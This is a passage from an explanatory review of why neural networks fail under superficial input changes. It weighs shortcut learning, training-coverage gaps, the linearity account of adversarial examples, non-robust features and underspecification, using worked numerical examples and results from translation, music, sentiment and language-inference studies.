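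Average losses of about 3 points are small but enough to reorder models with similar scores. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when words were replaced. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from fourteenth to ninth when sentence structures were changed.

Responding to political statements is closer to sentiment analysis, since a model has to say whether it agrees or disagrees. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Ceron and colleagues (2024) paraphrased statements from voting-advice applications or reversed their meaning by adding a negation or substituting an opposite. Larger models were more robust than smaller ones, but rewording still affected them, especially when it reversed the meaning.

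## Whether the failures have a common cause

Misspelling words, filtering recordings, adding sentences and paraphrasing are very different changes, yet networks with good test scores failed on all of them. If these failures have a common cause, one kind of fix might work for all of them. Otherwise, they would need separate fixes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for a common cause in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and they cite both Belinkov and Bisk's misspelling tests and Jia and Liang's distractor tests.

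### The argument from shortcuts

A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the usual test data but fails when the task is posed differently. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess whether a patient had pneumonia from how common it was there.

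The account can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The training data fit several rules equally well, and people intended only some of them.
2. Training favours the rule that is easiest for the network to learn, whether or not it is relevant to the task.
3. The held-out test comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same regularity and cannot expose the rule.
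4. A superficial change breaks the regularity and leaves the task intact.

It follows that the system fails on the changed input, although a person would see that the right answer is the same.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A fully connected network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

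A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. How easy a rule is to learn therefore depends on the network's design, the method of adjusting its weights and the cost function, as well as on the data. With the usual cost function for classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works.

### A worked example with two cues

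Suppose a collection has 500 waltzes and 500 tangos. Every waltz is slow and has three beats to the bar, and every tango is fast and has four. A simple system receives two numbers for each recording. The first, s, is 3 for slow music and −3 for fast. The second, r, is 1 for three beats and −1 for four. The system computes

score = a × s + b × r

and answers "waltz" if the score is positive and "tango" if it is negative. The weights a and b both start at zero.

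Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the numbers for speed are three times as large. In gradient descent, a weight moves in proportion to the input it multiplies, so each step raises a three times as much as b. Suppose training has reached a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A waltz then scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and a tango scores −5. The system is right on every training recording and on every held-out recording from the same collection. The logistic function converts a score of 5 into a probability of 99.3 per cent, so the loss is already low and further training changes little.

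Suppose someone speeds up a waltz without altering its rhythm. The score becomes 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and the system labels the recording a tango. It gets every such recording wrong, while a system that used only the beats would have been 100 per cent accurate before and after the change.

Adding a copy of each recording at the opposite speed, with its label unchanged, would repair the fault. Half of the waltzes and half of the tangos would then be fast, so speed would no longer predict the label, and training would push *a* towards zero. But if the waltzes had also come from discs with a faint hiss, their copies would have the same hiss, and the system could still rely on it even though it was protected against changes of speed.

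Natural exceptions in the data can have the same effect as the copies. If one recording in ten had the wrong speed for its dance, the system with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 would get all of those wrong. The loss would stay high until b was more than three times a, when the beats would determine the answer.

Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports an experiment of this kind with coloured digits. Colour was correlated with the label in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. When wrong labels in the training data were rare enough that shape predicted the label better than colour, ordinary training did well and a method designed to avoid misleading cues failed. Colour is presumably easier to detect than shape, so the second premise needs a qualification. Training favours an easy cue that is about as reliable as a harder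 one, but not always one that is clearly less reliable.

### The four premises and the four tasks

| Change | Cue the system probably relied on | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: misspelled words | Exact strings of letters | Training on the same kind of error |
| Music: ballroom recordings at a new speed | Speed, which competition rules tie to the dance | No repair tested |
| Music: pitch shifted by half a semitone | Notes at standard frequencies | Training on finely shifted copies |
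| Music: changes to the sound found by search | None identified | Single-step training failed; later methods partly worked |
| Question answering: misleading sentence added | Words shared with the question, and the type of answer | Training on such sentences, until their position and false answers changed |
| Sentiment: review edited to reverse its opinion | Words such as "horror" that happened to go with one label | Training on original and edited reviews together |
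| Sentiment: new sentence structure | None identified | Training on similar paraphrases, in part |

The first and third premises hold almost everywhere. For example, training on edited TED talks does not favor a network that tolerates misspellings, and testing on sentences from the same talks cannot show whether a network tolerates them.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. If a shortcut is any rule that passes the usual test and fails elsewhere, every brittle system uses one by definition, and the word describes the failure without explaining it. A shortcut explains a failure when researchers can name the cue the system relies on, give an independent reason why it was easy to learn, and show that changing only that cue changes the output.

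The ballroom recordings meet all three conditions. The labels were correlated with speed, the network had a separate weight for each delay between beats, and Sturm's method changed the speed while keeping the rhythm. Distractors also fit the conditions well, because changing one word of a distractor to match the question could be enough to mislead a network. When the retrained network failed on distractors in a new position, it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, as in the example with the hiss.

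The evidence from sentiment analysis is mixed. Word-counting classifiers gave "horror" a negative weight, which is a clear case of a misleading cue. The failures on new sentence structures are harder to classify, because Iyyer and colleagues measured how often they happened but did not identify a cue that the paraphrases had removed.

Misspellings fit the second premise poorly. Letter order is relevant to translation, not a confound, because it distinguishes "salt" from "last". A system that ignores a confound should do no worse on music or text where the confound is absent, but the translation network that ignored letter order did worse on clean text than the one that used it. The network that used letter order had learned to rely on relevant information too rigidly, which is a different fault from using the wrong information.

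The fourth premise is harder to support for changes to a sound that were found by search. Programs made a network assign "Wild Horses" to ten genres by altering many values slightly, and nobody has shown which regularity these changes broke. Geirhos and colleagues write only that adversarial examples "can at least partly be interpreted" as a result of shortcut learning.

### Missing coverage

A simpler explanation for the failures on misspelled words is that the training data contained too few of them. If so, a network need not have learned anything misleading. It had no chance to learn how to handle "nosie", just as someone who has studied only printed French may be unable to read a handwritten letter.

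Creager's thesis treats misleading cues and missing coverage as separate problems with separate remedies. To deal with misleading cues, it searches for subsets of the training data in which the cue and the label are related differently, then trains a system to use only the patterns that hold in all of them. To deal with missing coverage in systems that learn from records of actions and their consequences, it combines parts of existing records into new, plausible ones.

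The two explanations overlap, because a shortcut survives only where the data lack exceptions to it. In the dance example, the missing fast waltzes are a gap in coverage, and the link between speed and label is a shortcut. As with tuning in music, removing a misleading cue should lower the score on the original test, while filling a simple gap should not.

By this standard, the misspellings look mostly like a gap in training coverage. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained on random letter errors, scores on clean text hardly changed. Missing coverage also explains why deletions were the most useful errors to add, and it fits Peters and Martins' finding that being large and multilingual was not enough to make a translation system robust.

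Anyone can explain a network's failure after the fact by saying that its training data did not cover that kind of input. Testing this explanation requires counting how often such input occurs in the data, which researchers can seldom do for a commercial language model.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. This explanation requires neither a misleading cue nor a gap in the data. Earlier researchers had suspected instead that the networks are extremely non-linear, so that tiny changes have erratic effects.

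A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If x is the input, w the weights and η a small change, then

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The most harmful choice raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every term of w · η is then positive. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total grows by

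ε × m × n.

If four weights are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and ε is 0.1, the inputs change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the weighted total grows by 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08. This is ε times the average weight size times the number of weights, or 0.1 × 0.2 × 4. For a small image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the same limit on each pixel and the same average weight size give 0.1 × 0.2 × 784, or about 15.7.

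Random changes have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If all 784 weights have the same size and the signs of the changes are random, the typical total is ε × m × √n, or 0.1 × 0.2 × 28 = 0.56. A directed change of the same size per pixel has 28 times the effect. This fits what Prinz and colleagues found in music, where a directed change ruined a network's accuracy and random noise of about the same strength hardly affected it.

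Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6 per cent errors. A directed change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. For deep networks they replaced the weights with the gradient of the cost J, which shows how the cost responds to each input:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

A deep network misread 89.4 per cent of the digits after this change. A network of the same kind that had been trained on images altered in the same way misread 17.9 per cent.

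Two other remedies barely helped. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misread 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the deliberately altered images, depending on the kind of noise. Twelve separately trained networks combined still misread 91.1 per cent when the changes were aimed at the whole group. The failure of random noise counts against a simple version of the coverage explanation, because the training images included many altered versions of each digit, though almost none were altered in the harmful direction.

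The explanation also accounts for why an adversarial example can mislead several networks. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change designed to mislead one will tend to mislead the others. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later checked whether an image and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function. The two images did not, and the network was significantly less linear in the harmful direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. Many small changes might still add up in a network that is only roughly linear, but the simple formula would then predict their total effect poorly.

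Another difficulty comes from the two genre networks of Kereliuk and colleagues, a fully connected one that took in 513 values at a time and a convolutional one that took in 51,300. If only the number of inputs mattered, the convolutional network should have been easier to mislead, but it withstood much stronger changes. The number of inputs is therefore not enough to identify the more fragile network, though the explanation could still hold, because smaller weights could offset a larger n in the formula.

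The explanation applies poorly to text. An attacker cannot change every letter of a sentence by 1 per cent, and a distractor or a single misspelling is not a sum of tiny changes. An attack on the network's word vectors could exploit such a sum, but the attacker would still have to find real words that produce the new vectors.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the harmful directions carry real information about the label. They call any number that can be computed from an input a feature. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature f is useful if

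the average of y × f(x) is greater than zero,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when someone makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can turn it against the network.

To show that such features exist, they trained networks on photographs whose labels looked wrong:

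1. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a different label, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They stored it with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

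When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of object. An ordinarily trained network scored 95.3 per cent, and guessing would score 10. In a harsher version, the researchers gave all photographs of the same kind of object the same wrong label, so that whatever people could see in the photographs pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7 per cent. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the objects named by the new labels.

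Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, rebuilding the photographs to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A network trained on these photographs in the ordinary way had some resistance too.

They did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that some do not. The paper compares an attacked network with four others that differ only in their random starting weights. If a change to the input also alters the other networks' output, it probably uses a feature of the data, but if it affects only the attacked network, it exploits a blind spot in that network's weights. Weak attacks often exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly used features.

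Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured both kinds of adversarial photograph. Of the ordinary ones, 95.1 per cent kept the wrong label, but 85.7 per cent of those made to mislead only one network went back to the correct label.

They also repeated the rebuilding experiment. At one standard attack strength, a network trained in the ordinary way on rebuilt photographs was right only 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly against attacks. Their measurements suggest that the rebuilt photographs still contained fragile features. Removing such features from data is evidently much harder than it seemed from the first experiment.

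The inaudible sound in GTZAN was also predictive, but it seems to have mainly identified particular artists or recordings. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found were useful for photographs outside the training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. If they are real, a network that uses them detects something that people miss, and calling its rule a shortcut assumes that the features people use are the right ones.

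### Networks that differ only by chance

The shortcut argument implies that two networks trained in the same way on the same data should develop the same weakness. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training 100 copies of BERT for language inference. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on questions that exchange subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

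*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies, one that used the grammar of the sentences with some success and one that treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same held-out score. Details such as the random starting weights then determine which network the developer gets. A network that uses the right information could score as well as any other, but training may not find it. This differs from the situation in some datasets, where the best score requires a misleading cue.

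Researchers trained five copies of a large BERT model from scratch, each from a different random starting point, then trained each copy 20 separate times for language inference. The resulting 100 networks scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on tests with spelling errors, negations, antonyms and other changes.

The networks seem to have had several separate weaknesses. Those that did badly on one kind of change mostly did not do badly on the rest, although they should have if some networks were simply more prone to shortcuts than others. The correlation between accuracy on misspelled sentences and accuracy on the other kinds of test ranged from −0.1 to 0.4. Unreliable measurement cannot explain this weak link, because accuracy on misspelled sentences in one set of genres had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy on misspelled sentences in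 another.

Underspecification also limits what anyone can conclude from one trained network. Sturm's five experiments on ballroom music all examined a single network, which might have failed by chance. However, several simpler classifiers trained on the same recordings were also sensitive to speed, so the data probably contributed more than chance did.

### What each explanation predicts about repairs

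The explanations can be compared by asking which other changes a repaired system should withstand.

| Explanation | Repair it suggests | Where the repair should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Break the link between cue and label in the training data | Any change that alters the same cue |
| Missing coverage | Add inputs of the missing kind | Changes similar to the added ones |
| Linearity | Train on the most harmful small changes | Other small changes spread over many values |
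| Predictive features people do not use | Remove the features or penalise their use | Any attack on those features, perhaps with lower ordinary accuracy |
| Underspecification | Train several copies and choose with extra tests | Changes closely related to those tests |

Most repairs have carried over poorly to other kinds of input, as expected if the failures come from gaps in training coverage. Training on keyboard errors did not help with scrambled words, and Iyyer and colleagues warned that training on paraphrases might not help with structures outside their templates. Reliance on shortcuts can also explain why repairs are narrow, if each added example leaves other cues in place.

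The edited film reviews separate these two explanations better. Adding them to the training data also helped some networks, though not all, with product reviews, which the training data did not contain. More film reviews would not have filled a gap in the coverage of product reviews, but weakening a misleading cue could help wherever that cue had caused errors.

The linear explanation has a problem in music, where Kereliuk and colleagues trained with single-step alterations, the kind to use if that explanation is right, and the training failed. Such training had worked on handwritten digits, at least against single-step attacks, whereas the attacks on music took many steps. But a network that resists only the kind of attack it was trained on still has the problem that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

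No single explanation covers all the failures. Shortcuts best explain those involving the ballroom recordings, the distractors and the edited reviews, while gaps in the training data best explain those involving misspellings. The failures on sounds altered by changes found through search probably result from a combination of predictive features, blind spots in particular networks and the accumulation of small effects. In all these cases, neither ordinary training nor a held-out test from the same source penalizes a rule that fails outside that source, so many different faults can survive both.

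### Language inference with the nouns removed

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on one dataset for one task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by removing information that people need and measuring how much of each model's success remained. People often find a test item difficult or impossible to label without any of its nouns, so a model that still answers correctly must be using something else. This tests for shortcuts, not brittleness, because removing the nouns is not a superficial change.

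They measured success relative to guessing. If c is the score from guessing, the share retained is

R = 100 × (score on altered items − c) / (score on original items − c).

RoBERTa, an older network trained on MNLI, scored 87.8 per cent on the original items and 72.8 per cent without nouns. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3 per cent, so its retention, R, is 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72 per cent. For the language models, retention was also corrected, where possible, for a tendency to give one answer to nearly everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of the MNLI items without nouns, and the correction raised its retention from 22 to 49 per cent.

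The systems that answered directly each kept 36 to 72 per cent of their success on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. People wrote ANLI's sentences to fool strong models, which left fewer superficial cues in them. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43 per cent on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI. It was the only reasoning model and answered only 400 items per task, so its pattern may not be typical.

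Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference, although MNLI is old and widely copied, and a model could recognise an item even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text used for the OLMo models and found the first sentence of 72 per cent of the items in the first part of ANLI, but of only 21 per cent of those in MNLI. Yet the models kept less of their success on ANLI. Items whose text appeared in the collection were also no more robust than the rest.

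As a stronger check, they made 368 new items based mostly on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the second sentence of most items, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid MNLI's known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their success on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 per cent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 per cent). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their success on the cue-free items.

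This reversal is good evidence for shortcuts, because the advantage disappeared along with the words that carried the cues. However, most of the new items had only one label each, none of the volunteers who labeled them was a native English speaker, and the two styles differed in length as well as in cues.

However, the models scored 93 to 98 per cent on complete items without the cues, so they did not need them. A model can therefore use a shortcut when one is available and draw the inference when none is, and one cannot tell from a high MNLI score which it did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to missing words "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model".

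High retention need not indicate a shortcut either. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, five of the models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their success when given no evidence to read, although the wording of the questions offered few clues. The models had probably learned many of the answers already. That would be a flaw in a benchmark meant to test reading, but it might be useful to a doctor with a question.

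### Shortcuts in people and animals

If people use shortcuts as well, the account may describe learning in general rather than neural networks in particular. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems. They recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. Students who memorise a chapter can likewise do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the material.

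These parallels strengthen the third premise because they show that a test can reward the wrong rule whoever takes it. Teachers can respond by setting essay questions, much as researchers test models on altered inputs. The parallels also show that a system can take a shortcut without being stupid. Expecting a cow in a field is sensible, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings.

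Geirhos and colleagues report that people's judgements suffer much less than networks' when the usual context is missing. In Jia and Liang's test with one random distractor, people lost far fewer points than the systems. People and systems may both have used the shortcut of matching words between question and paragraph, but most of the people evidently checked the name or the date before they answered.
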